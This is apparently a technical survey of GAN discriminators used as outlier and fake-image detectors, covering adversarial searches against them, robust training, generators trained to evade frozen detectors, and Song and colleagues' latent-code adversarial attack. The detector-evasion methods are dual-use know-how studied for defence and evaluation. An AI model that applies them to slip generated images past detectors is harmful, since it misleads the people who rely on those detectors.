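The pixel version of OpenGAN-0 is a convolutional GAN trained directly on images. For the feature version, Kong and Ramanan train an ordinary classifier on the familiar classes. They then represent each image by the 512 numbers in the layer just before the classifier's output, and train the GAN on those vectors. The feature version's discriminator is about 2 MB, compared with 11 MB for the pixel version. The feature version needs class labels, and it can't use image information that the classifier has discarded.

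To compare the two, they split the classes within each dataset into familiar classes and outliers. For datasets with ten classes, they chose six at random as familiar and used the other four as outliers. For TinyImageNet, they used 20 familiar classes and 180 outlier classes. The table gives the mean AUROC over five random splits, next to two simpler scores: the classifier's highest class probability, and the distance to the nearest training image in feature space.

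| Dataset | Highest class probability | Nearest neighbour, features | OpenGAN-0, pixels | OpenGAN-0, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.886 | 0.888 | 0.881 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.757 | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.692 | 0.795 | 0.907 |

Using features instead of pixels helped most on SVHN and TinyImageNet and made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the pixel version did slightly worse than the classifier's highest probability, which needs no GAN.

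Much of the gain comes from using features instead of pixels. On SVHN, this change raised the AUROC of nearest-neighbour search from 0.534 to 0.888. Kong and Ramanan also tested a BiGAN, a GAN with an added encoder that lets it reconstruct images. Scoring SVHN images by the BiGAN's pixel reconstruction error gave an AUROC of 0.822. Replacing reconstruction error with the discriminator's output raised this to 0.880, replacing pixels with features raised it to 0.976, and making both changes raised it to 0.993.

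### What a validation set of outliers concedes

OpenGAN-0 never trains on outliers, but Kong and Ramanan use outliers to choose its checkpoint, so the detector still benefits from information about what it will face. In the splits within a single dataset, the validation outliers come from the same classes as the outliers used for scoring. Kong and Ramanan also write that they both tuned all methods and reported AUROC on the validation sets. As described, each figure in the table is the best checkpoint's score on the same set used to select it, and it probably overstates performance on unknown kinds of outliers. They took several rival methods' figures from those methods' own papers, where the tuning may have differed.

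Their tests across datasets are better evidence. TinyImageNet supplied the familiar images, and CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes took turns as the outliers for tuning or training and as the outliers for testing. That makes sixteen pairs, four of them with the same source in both roles. On those four, every method scored at least 0.968. The averages over the twelve mismatched pairs look different:

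| Detector | Mean AUROC, 12 mismatched pairs | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, pixels | 0.512 | 0.100 |
| Outlier exposure, features | 0.893 | 0.699 |
| OpenGAN-0, pixels | 0.944 | 0.550 |
| OpenGAN-0, features | 0.980 | 0.934 |
| OpenGAN, pixels | 0.959 | 0.835 |
| OpenGAN, features | 0.980 | 0.967 |

Outlier exposure on pixels performs at chance when the test outliers differ from the training outliers. OpenGAN-0 on features performs almost as well when the validation outliers differ from the test outliers, so they can still be used to choose a good checkpoint. This is less safe on pixels, where the checkpoint chosen using CIFAR-10 scored 0.550 on handwritten digits. For the feature version, adding real outliers to the loss raised the lowest score but not the mean.

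However, these outliers may be easy to detect. MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images are 28 or 32 pixels wide, and Kong and Ramanan enlarged them to TinyImageNet's 64, which blurred them, so a detector could score well just by picking up the blur. A Gaussian mixture model, which estimates the density of familiar features with no adversarial training, averaged 0.945 over all sixteen pairs, compared with 0.984 for each of the two feature-based versions of OpenGAN, so most of the performance again did not depend on a GAN.

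OpenGAN-0 did much worse on the harder task of finding pixels in Cityscapes street scenes that belong to none of 19 listed classes, such as those showing a stroller. These outliers share their lighting, camera and surroundings with the familiar pixels. OpenGAN-0 scored 0.549 on pixels and 0.709 on features from a segmentation network, while the network's own highest class probability scored 0.721. Outlier exposure on features reached 0.861 and the full OpenGAN 0.885. The full version reached 0.761 with outliers from only 10 training images, and 0.849 with outliers from 50. Someone who can collect and label a few dozen relevant outliers should therefore train on them rather than only use them to pick a checkpoint.

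Kong and Ramanan warn that a validation set with an unknown bias could ruin the detector. They also found that the detector's outputs are not calibrated, so a cut-off of 0.5 is unreliable even when the AUROC is high. Choosing a usable cut-off also requires outliers, which should be different from those used to calculate the final score.

### Moving the generated images to the edge of the data

A builder with no outliers at all can try to make the generator produce better negatives. An ordinary generator aims for the middle of the real data, where negatives are least useful for detection. Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019), in *Fence GAN*, change its target to the boundary. Their generator minimises

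mean of log |α − D(G(z))| + β / (mean distance of the generated images from their average)

The first part of the generator's loss is lowest when generated images score exactly α, a number between 0 and 1 that the builder picks to mark the boundary. The other part penalises generated images that bunch together, since otherwise they could all end up at one spot on the boundary. The discriminator keeps its usual loss, except that a factor γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of errors on generated images. Without this factor, the discriminator might reject real images near the boundary to reject the generated ones beside them.

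With this weighting, the ideal discriminator is p/(p + γq), which equals α where p/q = γα/(1 − α). Ngo and colleagues set both α and γ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so the generated images should gather where real images are half as dense as generated ones. For MNIST they set both to 0.1, which moves the boundary further out, to where generated images are 90 times as dense as real ones.

Each CIFAR-10 test treated one class as anomalous and the other nine as normal. The discriminator's output alone gave an AUROC of at least 0.60 for every class, and it was the best of the compared methods for all but one. With birds as the anomaly, it reached 0.60, while GANomaly, an earlier reconstruction-based method, scored just above 0.50. However, the methods it beat were weak, and an AUROC of 0.60 is still close to chance.

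The method fell short of its design in the test with ships as the anomaly. The generated images' scores spread over the whole range instead of settling at the target of 0.5. The logarithm may be one reason, because its gradient grows without limit as a score approaches α and can push the generator past it. Ships averaged 0.521, while aeroplanes, which the discriminator had trained on as normal images, averaged 0.505. A cut-off between the two averages would flag the typical aeroplane and pass the typical ship. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the two classes are hard to tell apart because they are similar. They also tuned α, β and γ separately for each dataset and describe no validation set. A user without example anomalies would have no clear way to choose these values.

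### Several generators and discriminators

Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, ask why discriminators help to find anomalies at all, when standard theory predicts that they end up guessing. Their answer is that the theory assumes the full distribution of real images, whereas training uses a finite set of them. They consider a Wasserstein critic under an exact 1-Lipschitz constraint and a generator that spreads its images over a region S. They prove that the best critic satisfies

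D∗(x) = max_i [D∗(x_i) − ‖x − x_i‖] for every x in S

where the x_i are the training images. Inside S, the critic pushes every score as low as the constraint allows, so the score drops with distance from the training images. An anomaly in S that lies far from all of them gets a low score. Outside S and the training set, the objective leaves the score open.

In the earlier example, with real data from N(0,1) and generated data from N(1,1), the best critic given the full distributions is −x, which gives the implausible value −10 a score of 10. Given a finite sample whose lowest value is −3, with a score of 3, the formula lowers the score at −10 to 3 − 7 = −4. But the generated density at −10 is about 10⁻²⁷, so no training run would draw a value there and push the score down. The theorem therefore describes actual critics only where the generator produces images often enough to affect training.

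This gives a reason to use several generators, which together are likely to cover a larger region. Han and colleagues train three generators and three discriminators, updating one randomly chosen pair at each step, and average the anomaly scores of all nine pairs. This takes about three times as long as training one GAN. They applied it to four existing methods, with each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the anomaly:

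| Method | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, ensemble | Retinal scans, single | Retinal scans, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 0.611 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.800 |
| EGBAD | 0.462 | 0.538 | 0.610 | 0.705 |
| GANomaly | 0.620 | 0.714 | 0.637 | 0.741 |
| Skip-GANomaly | 0.731 | 0.868 | 0.766 | 0.869 |

The mean AUROC rose every time, but the scores for individual classes changed erratically. For Skip-GANomaly, the score with birds as the anomaly rose from 0.448 to 0.998, while the score with frogs fell from 0.931 to 0.764. For three of the four methods, the single-model figures on CIFAR-10 come from the original papers, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gain.

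The results also support the theorem less than they may seem to, because the theorem concerns the critic's output and these methods mostly score images in another way. Their generators contain an encoder, so they can reconstruct an input image. The usual anomaly score adds the reconstruction error to the distance between the discriminator's internal features for the image and for its reconstruction. Han and colleagues argue that the reconstruction of an anomaly tends to look normal, which makes both the error and the distance large. They also found that a single discriminator represented training images and new normal images differently, a sign of the overfitting seen in BigGAN, and that the ensemble largely removed this difference.

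### Frozen features for detecting generated images

Ojha and colleagues relied even more on features and dropped adversarial training. Their task is narrower, since a fake-image detector should accept photographs of any subject and flag only generated images. They found that a detector trained to separate real from fake treats "real" as a sink class, so they looked for features that had not been trained for that task. They chose the last layer of CLIP's image network, which outputs 768 numbers per image, and kept the network's weights frozen.

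They classify these vectors in two ways. Nearest-neighbour classification stores the vectors of the 720,000 photographs and ProGAN images that Wang and colleagues used for training, and labels a new image by the closest stored vector or by a vote among the closest few. The second method trains a single linear layer on the same vectors. The stored vectors take up about 2.2 GB at 32-bit precision, while the linear layer has fewer than a thousand weights. The table compares the average accuracy of both methods and of Wang and colleagues' detector on real and generated images.

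| Test set | Trained detector | Nearest neighbours (9) | Linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion | 51.3% | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Latent diffusion with guidance | 51.9% | 72.0% | 73.8% |
| Guided diffusion | 51.9% | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| DALL-E | 52.3% | 81.5% | 86.8% |
| SAN (sharpens small images) | 47.7% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| CRN (trained on a perceptual loss) | 87.6% | 69.3% | 59.5% |
| Mean of all 19 sets | 64.7% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

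The gains on diffusion models are large, but the 2023 results already showed weak spots. Accuracy stayed near 70% on guided diffusion and near 60% on SAN, and both remedies did worse on CRN than the detector they were meant to replace. The linear layer's poor accuracy on CRN is mostly due to the cut-off, because its average precision there was 96.7%.

Nearest neighbours also raised more false alarms than the trained detector. Over the 19 sets, it accepted an average of 92.6% of real images, compared with 99.5% for the trained detector. At those average rates, in a stream of 10,000 images of which 100 were generated, the trained detector would catch about 30 generated images and wrongly flag about 50 real ones. Nearest neighbours would catch about 76 and wrongly flag about 740.

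Freezing the weights was important, because when Ojha and colleagues trained the whole CLIP network on the same task, its mean accuracy was 60.6%, lower than the older detector's. Performance also depended on where the features came from. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels did worse and did not clearly separate real images from fake ones. The choice of training generator mattered less. A linear layer trained on latent diffusion images reached a mean average precision of 97.3% on GAN images, compared with 60.2% for a fully trained network.

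By 2026, Shuai and colleagues had found that CLIP's focus on what an image shows can interfere with detection. They trained a linear layer on frozen CLIP features to detect face manipulation, and it scored 84.8 on the collection used for training but only 66.4 and 65.7 on two others. They then subtracted the part of each feature vector that lay along the directions that best separate one person from another. The scores on the unfamiliar collections rose to at most 67.8 and 67.0, and removing more did not reliably help. Gains this small could be noise, and even if they are real, identity explains little of the drop from 84.8. The 2023 linear layer had scored only 66.6% on face swaps, so faces were already a weak point before anyone proposed this cause.

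Their full method trains one copy of CLIP instead of keeping the detector frozen. It uses a second, frozen copy to estimate which directions carry content, and suppresses those directions in the trained copy. Shuai and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 97.3% on the benchmark from 2023, again with only ProGAN images in training, so full training can work if something limits the reliance on content. By default, the method estimates the content directions from a whole batch of test images, so an image's score depends partly on the other images in the batch. Shuai and colleagues argue that this effect is small. A tester can avoid it by estimating the directions for each image separately, which raises the time for that step from about 3 to 51 milliseconds per image.

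## Searching for images that a discriminator wrongly accepts

All the results so far come from test images chosen without using the discriminator's scores. A search holds the discriminator's weights fixed and uses its scores to change an image until the score is high enough for the discriminator to accept it. A discriminator needs this kind of test if it will face an attacker or supply the training signal for another network.

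### How a search differs from a sample

Suppose a discriminator wrongly accepts one in a million images of some kind. A test on 10,000 random images of that kind has only about a 1% chance of including even one of them. A search doesn't depend on luck in this way, because the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels gives the small change that raises the score fastest. The basic step is

x ← x + η ∇ log(D(x) / (1 − D(x)))

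where η is the step size, and any pixel that leaves the allowed range goes back to the nearest allowed value. The formula uses the logit because the probability D(x) is almost flat near 0 and 1, which would stall the search on images that the discriminator confidently rejects.

For the linear classifier of sevens and ones, such steps lead to the highest-scoring image if nothing limits them. The classifier had 784 weights of +0.02 or −0.02, and a real seven scored 1.0. The highest-scoring image has every pixel with a positive weight set to 1 and every other pixel set to 0, so it looks like a black-and-white map of the weights' signs. If half the weights are positive, it scores 7.84.

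Deep networks have the same problem, even though they aren't linear over such distances. They extrapolate when scoring images unlike those in the training set, so some scores are too low and others too high, and a search for the maximum score finds images whose scores are too high.

### Small changes, free optimisation and further training

A tester can start from a generated image and run projected gradient descent on it, keeping the result within a small distance ε of the original. The result usually looks the same as the original, flaws included, so accepting it is a mistake. But a small change can also make the image more realistic. In the example with real values from N(0,1) and generated values from N(1,1), the optimal discriminator gives the generated value 1 an output of 0.38. Moving the value to 0.49, which is an ordinary real value, raises the output to just above one half. The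 tester should check that the original flaws are still visible, and should also try random changes of the same size, which should get far fewer images accepted.

Free optimisation starts from noise and can move any distance from it. In the one-number example, the logit is 0.5 − x, so the search lowers x until it reaches the end of the range. With images, the search tends to produce speckle, repeated textures or extreme colours. The failure is easy to recognise because the image shows nothing recognisable, yet the discriminator scores it above almost all held-out real images. Ordinary networks usually fail this test, so failure alone is of little use for comparing discriminators.

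The tester can also freeze the discriminator D and keep training the generator G to maximise E_z[log D(G(z))]. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the best possible generator outputs the highest-scoring image for every latent code. This objective doesn't reward variety, or resemblance to the data beyond what the frozen score measures.

In normal training, the discriminator's updates prevent this outcome. If generated images pile up in one place, q rises there and the ideal output p/(p + q) falls. Suppose the generator in the example makes values from N(μ,1), starting at μ = 1. Against the frozen discriminator, every training step lowers μ, and μ never settles. If the discriminator returns to its optimum after each step, its logit has slope −μ. This slope pushes the generated values left while μ is positive, is zero at μ = 0, and pushes them right if μ becomes negative.

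The same reasoning applies when any image generator uses a frozen discriminator's score as its reward. The images may improve at first as the generator removes flaws that the discriminator can detect, but later the score can keep rising while the images get worse or more alike. The tester can't detect this change from the score alone and needs a separate measure, such as the variety of the images or the share that a newly trained fake-image detector catches.

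### Training a discriminator against small changes

Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *From Adversarial Training to Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that an ordinary discriminator's decisions are too easy to flip, and that a more robust discriminator would train a better generator. Their method, Rob-GAN, runs five steps of projected gradient descent on each real image before the discriminator trains on it. In their illustration of why this should help, the ordinary discriminator keeps all images close to its decision boundary, so a tiny change makes a generated image pass as real. The robust one requires a much larger change.

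The drawing is a conceptual sketch, not based on measurements. One could test the idea by attacking the same generated images at increasing ε, recording the smallest change that reverses each discriminator's verdict on each image, and comparing the two discriminators' medians. This test would be especially important because Rob-GAN attacks real images during GAN training, while the sketch concerns generated ones.

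Liu and Hsieh argue briefly that a robust discriminator leads to larger generator updates. Suppose a change of size s in the generator's weights moves any generated image by at most L_G · s. If an image has to move by ‖δ‖ to pass as real, the weights must change by at least ‖δ‖/L_G. But this bound only gives the minimum distance the weights would have to move. It doesn't show that training moves them that far or in a useful direction, and Liu and Hsieh leave a rigorous analysis for later.

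The experiments favour adversarial training. On 143 ImageNet classes, Rob-GAN overtook SN-GAN, a leading class-conditional GAN at the time, on Inception Score after 25 passes over the data at 64 by 64 pixels and 50 at 128 by 128. Liu and Hsieh also changed the AC-GAN loss so that the auxiliary classifier learns only from real images. They tested both losses with and without the attack, and the attack greatly sped up training with the new loss. This speed-up is measured in passes over the data, but each pass takes more computation because the attack adds five gradient computations for every batch of real images.

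Their robustness figures measure how often the auxiliary classifier picks the right class, after extra training on that task. On the 64-pixel images, it was right 32.4% of the time without an attack and 13.7% under an attack of size 0.03, compared with 20.05% and 8.32% for ordinary adversarial training. They scale pixels from −1 to 1, so 0.03 is about four of the usual 256 brightness levels. A network could improve on this measure even if its decision between real and generated images remained just as easy to flip.

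Liu and Hsieh adversarially trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and tracked how steeply its loss changed around individual images. The steepness settled at a low level around training images but kept growing around test images. The protection from adversarial training therefore did not fully extend to new images from the same source, much as BigGAN's discriminator did far worse on validation images than on training images.

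Zhou and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled*, work on generated images instead. They subtract λρ from the discriminator's objective, where

ρ = E_z[ max over ‖v‖ < δ of (D(G(z)) − D(G(z) + v))² ]

and D is the raw score before any sigmoid. The penalty is large if a change smaller than δ can shift the scores of generated images a long way.

They prove a bound on the average change in score by comparing the best discriminator with one that always outputs zero. With the original GAN loss, the zero discriminator has an objective of −2 log 2, about −1.386, and no penalty. The best discriminator must do at least as well, and its objective before the penalty can't exceed zero, so its penalty, λρ, is at most 1.386. The average change in score is therefore at most √(1.386/λ), or about 0.12 when λ = 100.

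This guarantee covers only changes smaller than δ to the current generator's images, and only on average. With λ = 100, the score of one image in a hundred could still shift by 1.18 while the other scores stayed the same. Even a small shift can flip the discriminator's decision, since an image that scores −0.05 needs a shift of only 0.05 to reach a threshold of zero. A discriminator can also meet the bound easily by giving every image a score near zero, which would make it useless.

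The effect on image quality was large. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained network's features on real and generated images; lower is better. The feature penalty is a stronger variant that limits both changes in the discriminator's last hidden layer and the size of its final weights.

| Dataset and loss | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Score penalty ρ | Feature penalty |
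|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original GAN | 34.25 | 30.22 | 24.06 | 24.50 |
| CIFAR-10, least squares | 32.03 | 29.72 | 27.42 | 25.22 |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein | 41.58 | 26.20 | 28.42 | 24.90 |
| CelebA faces, original GAN | 34.63 | 19.61 | 12.04 | 12.15 |
| CelebA faces, least squares | 36.27 | 21.56 | 15.60 | 11.45 |
| CelebA faces, Wasserstein | 53.50 | 16.12 | 14.16 | 13.40 |

The feature penalty beat the gradient penalty in every row of the table, and the score penalty beat it in all but one. Zhou and Krähenbühl then drew 55 random combinations of loss, architecture and training settings and compared four versions of each on CIFAR-10. The feature penalty was best in 37 and worst in 3, while training without a penalty was worst in 39. This comparison is better evidence than the table, because they tuned the settings separately for each combination in the table.

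*Robust Generative Adversarial Network* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2020) applies worst-case changes to real images, generated images and latent codes, and reports better results on five existing GANs. The ideal discriminator is still a ratio of densities, but each density is now a mixture of the original and a worst-case version a small distance away. Training therefore constrains the score in a thin layer around the original data and leaves it unconstrained further away. All three methods help GANs to train, but none gives a reason to trust the score when an image is freely optimised to raise it.

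### Flaws that GAN training leaves behind

A generator can also finish training with flaws that training against its discriminator did not remove. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated “knowledge gaps”*, studied these flaws by training detectors to recognize the output of finished generators. Their main experiments used StyleGAN2, a GAN known for realistic faces, on 256 by 256 pixel photographs. A detector trained on images from 15 separately trained StyleGAN2 generators caught 99.3% of the images from generators not used in its training, and it correctly classified at least 95% of held-out photographs. Detectors trained on a single generator were not reliable on others, so it is better to train on several.

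Pathak and Dufour call the shared flaws knowledge gaps. Each generator was trained to get high scores from its own discriminator, but a separate network could still identify almost all its images as generated. They don't report how the original discriminators scored those images, so some discriminators may have detected the flaws even though training didn't correct them in the generator.

They then trained new generators to fool a frozen detector as well as their own discriminator. The generator's loss became

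−[log D(G(z)) + φ log C(G(z))]

where C(x) is the frozen detector's probability that x is real and φ sets its weight. The discriminator D kept training as usual.

For DCGAN, a small GAN trained on handwritten digits, a large enough φ let the generator fool the detector in its loss. Other detectors still identified its images as generated, and at very large φ the digits became malformed. StyleGAN2 needed only φ = 0.001 and learned to fool its detector early in training. The two settings differ in the generator, the images and the detector, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the different results.

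How well the method worked against other detectors depended on their architecture. Each number below is the mean share of generated images that unseen detectors detected.

| Detector architecture | Generator trained to fool ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

A generator that had learned to fool one ResNet-50 could fool other ResNet-50s, but Inception-v3 detectors still caught about half its images. Pathak and Dufour infer that each architecture detects a different set of flaws. With MobileNetV2, which has about a tenth as many weights as the others, even copies of the same architecture differed. Generators trained to fool two of the ten copies almost completely evaded those two, but six other copies caught at least 98% of their images. A tester who uses only one detector,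 or several of the same design, can therefore badly underestimate a generator's remaining flaws.

Detection recovered when new detectors were trained on the new generators' images. They caught 99.6% of images from unseen generators of the same round. Pathak and Dufour repeated the process with ResNet-50 detectors, requiring each round of generators to fool a detector from every earlier round. The detectors' success on images from their own round fell slowly, to 85.8% in the fifth round. FID stayed between 36.4 and 37.0 throughout, so the generators' flaws had changed without any measurable loss of quality. Generators trained separately from different random weights mostly ended up with the same new flaws.

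The retrained detectors also stopped recognising most images from the original generators, and every detector from the second round onwards caught fewer than 1% of them. A detector updated using only the latest images may therefore miss older ones, so both the training and test sets should include images from earlier generators.

Pathak and Dufour describe an earlier experiment in which Chai and colleagues fine-tuned a generator against a detector that examines small patches of an image. The detector's accuracy dropped significantly, but accuracy recovered with a second detector trained on the fine-tuned generator's images. Researchers have also found that targeted attacks can fool fake-image detectors, as they can other neural networks.

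### Sampled faces and the highest-scoring face

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists possible holes in the argument that superhuman AI would threaten human survival. Grace draws an analogy with faces: machine learning systems have learned what human faces look like in great detail, so they may be able to learn human values well too. One objection in the discussion of Grace's list was that if someone asks such a system for the most face-like image possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face. The discussion also raised the question of whether the highest-scoring image is a fair test of what a network has learned.

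A commenter replied that face generators don't work by maximising a score. Setting a GAN's latent code to all zeros, the most probable value, gives a perfectly normal face, and the commenter posted one from a version of StyleGAN2. Another commenter extended the point to diffusion models, where a classifier can steer a model of realistic images towards a goal. Such a system produces images that score well and still look real because it never optimises the score alone. On this view, maximising a classifier's score produces a strange image, but nobody needs to generate images that way.

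The best counterargument is that a learned measure of value has to pick out the best examples, since someone who wants an excellent essay has little use for a typical one. Choosing by that measure is a search, and the harder the search, the more reliable the measure has to be. Staying close to typical examples helps, but it works for faces because faces are common in the training data. The commenter predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces, if any, when steered toward them. If so, staying close to typical examples would also rule out good plans that are unlike anything tried before.

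Much of the disagreement comes from comparing two different functions, the generator and the discriminator. A normal face from a generator is weak evidence of how its discriminator would score strange images. One defender of the analogy accepted this and made the narrower claim that learned models of faces don't leave out any important feature, even if it is very hard to build classifiers that withstand a search for images they wrongly accept.

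Pathak and Dufour's experiment gives some support to both sides. They trained StyleGAN2 generators to fool a frozen detector, while a discriminator that was still training kept the faces realistic, and FID did not get worse. But keeping the images typical did not make the frozen detector's score reliable, because the detector now rated nearly all the generated faces as real.

Another comment predicted that a generator would start to produce strange, inhuman images if it kept training after its discriminator stopped. Pathak and Dufour's results don't test this, because their discriminators never stopped training. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same finished GAN further, freezing the discriminator in only one, and compare the variety and realism of their images at regular intervals.

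## The method of Song and colleagues for building adversarial examples with a generator

Song and colleagues searched the latent codes of a trained generator for images that an ordinary classifier mislabels. A search that can change every pixel freely usually ends at an unrecognisable image. Because their search changes only the code, it can reach only images that the generator makes, which are more likely to look like real digits or faces.

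### What counts as an unrestricted adversarial example

Let I be the set of all digital images of some format, and O the set of legitimate images, those that people find realistic. An oracle o stands for human judgement. It gives each image in O one of K labels and has no value outside O. The target classifier f gives one of the same K labels to every image in I, legitimate or not. The unrestricted adversarial examples are the set

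A_u = {x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x)}

Song and colleagues first called them Generative Adversarial Examples, and the abstract on the conference's website still does. For perturbation-based adversarial examples, let T be a set of test images in O. Then

A_p = {x ∈ O : some x′ ∈ T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)}

Every x in A_p is in O and has o(x) ≠ f(x), so it is also in A_u. The definition of A_u omits A_p's other conditions, which relate x to a nearby test image.

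Without them, the definition also covers ordinary mistakes. One of the classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked labels 98.4% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits correctly, so about 160 of those digits are unrestricted adversarial examples without any attack. A_u is empty only if f agrees with people on every legitimate image, whereas A_p can be empty even if f makes many mistakes, as long as the images it misclassifies are all far from the test images it gets right.

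Some later work defines unrestricted adversarial examples more narrowly. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) require such an example to come from a generator, with a latent code close to one whose image f labels correctly. This definition fits the examples that the 2018 search looks for, but it excludes most of A_u.

### The attack in order

An ideal generator g(z, y) would produce every legitimate image of class y and nothing else. An attacker could then find all of A_u by looking for codes z with f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. Actual generators miss some legitimate images and produce some malformed ones, so the practical attack ends with a human check:

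1. Train an AC-GAN on labelled images.
2. Choose a source class, which the image should show, and a target class, which f should wrongly report. Draw a starting code z⁰ with each coordinate from N(0,1).
3. Starting at z = z⁰, take T gradient steps of size α on the code to reduce the loss L = L0 + λ1·L1 + λ2·L2.
4. Run f on the final image. If f reports the target class, keep the image. Otherwise, draw a new starting code and search again.
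5. Ask people what each kept image shows, and count it as a success only if they choose the source class.

The algorithm checks f only after the last step, so it discards a search that reaches an image f mislabels but ends on one f labels correctly. It also restarts until it finds an image that f mislabels, so collecting 1,000 images doesn't mean there was an error near every starting code. Anyone repeating the attack should record the number of restarts. In the published pseudocode, the assignment meant to store a successful image is reversed, so the loop would never end.

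Song and colleagues trained the AC-GAN on all the images in each dataset, because they assumed an attacker could collect many images, but trained the classifiers only on the training portion. The difference is small for MNIST, where the AC-GAN had 70,000 images and the classifiers had 60,000. For SVHN, the AC-GAN had 630,420 images and the classifier had 73,257. Some of the errors found on SVHN may therefore come from kinds of house numbers that were missing from the classifier's training set, and training on more ordinary data could have fixed those errors.

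### The three terms of the loss

The first term rewards the wrong answer:

L0 = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source))

where f(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y. In the untargeted form, any wrong class will do, and L0 becomes −log of the highest probability that f gives to any class except the source. If f gives the source class 0.90 and two others 0.07 and 0.03, the untargeted L0 is 2.66, while an attack aimed at the less likely of the two wrong classes starts from 3.51.

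The second term keeps the code near its starting point:

L1 = (1/m) Σ max(|z_i − z_i⁰| − ε, 0)

where m is the number of coordinates in the code. Each coordinate can move by up to ε at no cost, and beyond that the cost rises in proportion to the distance. In this formula ε limits movement in the latent code, not in the pixels. Song and colleagues added L1 for variety, since without it the search might converge to the same image of each class from every starting code.

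The third term uses the auxiliary classifier c from the AC-GAN:

L2 = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source))

L2 is small when c assigns the image to the source class. Song and colleagues hoped that c and f would make largely unrelated mistakes, so that c could help keep the image in its class while f misclassified it. If the two networks make the same mistakes, L2 works against L0, and the search has trouble reaching images that fool both.

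For example, the search might move the coordinates of a two-coordinate code by 0.05 and 0.25. With ε = 0.1, the first move adds no penalty and the second is 0.15 over the limit, so L1 is 0.15/2 = 0.075. With λ1 = 50, the penalty is 3.75. If f gives the target class a probability of 0.02, L0 is 3.91, and with λ2 = 0 the total loss is 7.66.

Moving the second coordinate another 0.05 away adds 1.25 to the penalty. If the move raises the target class's probability to 0.10, L0 drops to 2.30 and the total loss falls to 7.30. If it raises the probability only to 0.05, L0 drops to 3.00 and the total loss rises to 8.00.

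L1 is an average over the coordinates, so moving a single coordinate adds much less to the penalty when the code has more of them. In a code of 128 coordinates, a common size, moving one by 3.1 gives a penalty of 1.17. A coordinate that far from its starting value may well be outside the range the generator usually received in training.

### The published settings

Song and colleagues released code for training the AC-GAN and running the attack, and the code's instructions refer users to the settings below. Two of the MNIST classifiers were trained with a certified defence, which provides a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction on a given image. The other classifiers were trained on perturbed images, a method called adversarial training. The last column gives αλ1/m, the distance the penalty alone moves a coordinate in one step once the coordinate is more than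 ε from its starting value, assuming m = 128.

| Attack | λ1 | λ2 | ε | α | T | αλ1/128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained, targeted | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 500 | 0.39 |
| MNIST, certified (Raghunathan and colleagues), untargeted | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 7.8 |
| MNIST, certified (Kolter and Wong), untargeted | 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0.78 |
| SVHN, targeted | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.078 |
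| SVHN, targeted, with added noise | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.39 |
| CelebA, target "male" | 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 200 | 0.78 |
| CelebA, target "female" | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 200 | 0.078 |

In most rows, the penalty's step is larger than the free range, which is 2ε wide, so a coordinate just outside the range jumps past the other side. In the second row, the jump would be 7.8, while a coordinate drawn from N(0,1) is almost never further than 4 from zero. If the released implementation follows the pseudocode and m is near 128, some final codes may be far from their starting points despite the penalty. Anyone repeating the attack can check this by recording the largest change in any coordinate, and can use a smaller α if that change is too large.

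### Adding noise, and perturbation attacks as a special case

In a second version of the attack, the search can also alter the pixels directly. The image becomes

g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

where τ holds one adjustable number per pixel value. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so no value changes by more than ε_attack. The search adjusts z and τ together, and at each step it scales the gradient for τ to length 1, which Song and colleagues found effective. They set ε_attack to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on SVHN and CelebA.

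Song and colleagues argue that small noise leaves the quality and true label of an image unchanged. On MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 is plainly visible. The search also draws the starting values of τ from N(0,1), so the image carries noise typically about 0.19 in size before the first step.

An ordinary perturbation attack is a special case of the noise version, with a list of test images in place of the AC-GAN. In this case, z is a whole number, g(z, y) is the z-th test image of class y, z⁰ is drawn at random, λ2 = 0 and λ1 grows without limit. The growing λ1 prevents the search from switching to another test image, so only the noise can change. The attack then searches for the pixel changes of at most ε_attack that most increase the target class's probability, which is close to what FGSM and PGD do.

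### What keeps the images legitimate

The attack loss does not include the discriminator's score, so it does not penalize a code for producing an image the discriminator would reject. The auxiliary classifier enters the loss only through L2, and λ2 is zero in every MNIST run, so the classifier had no influence on those searches.

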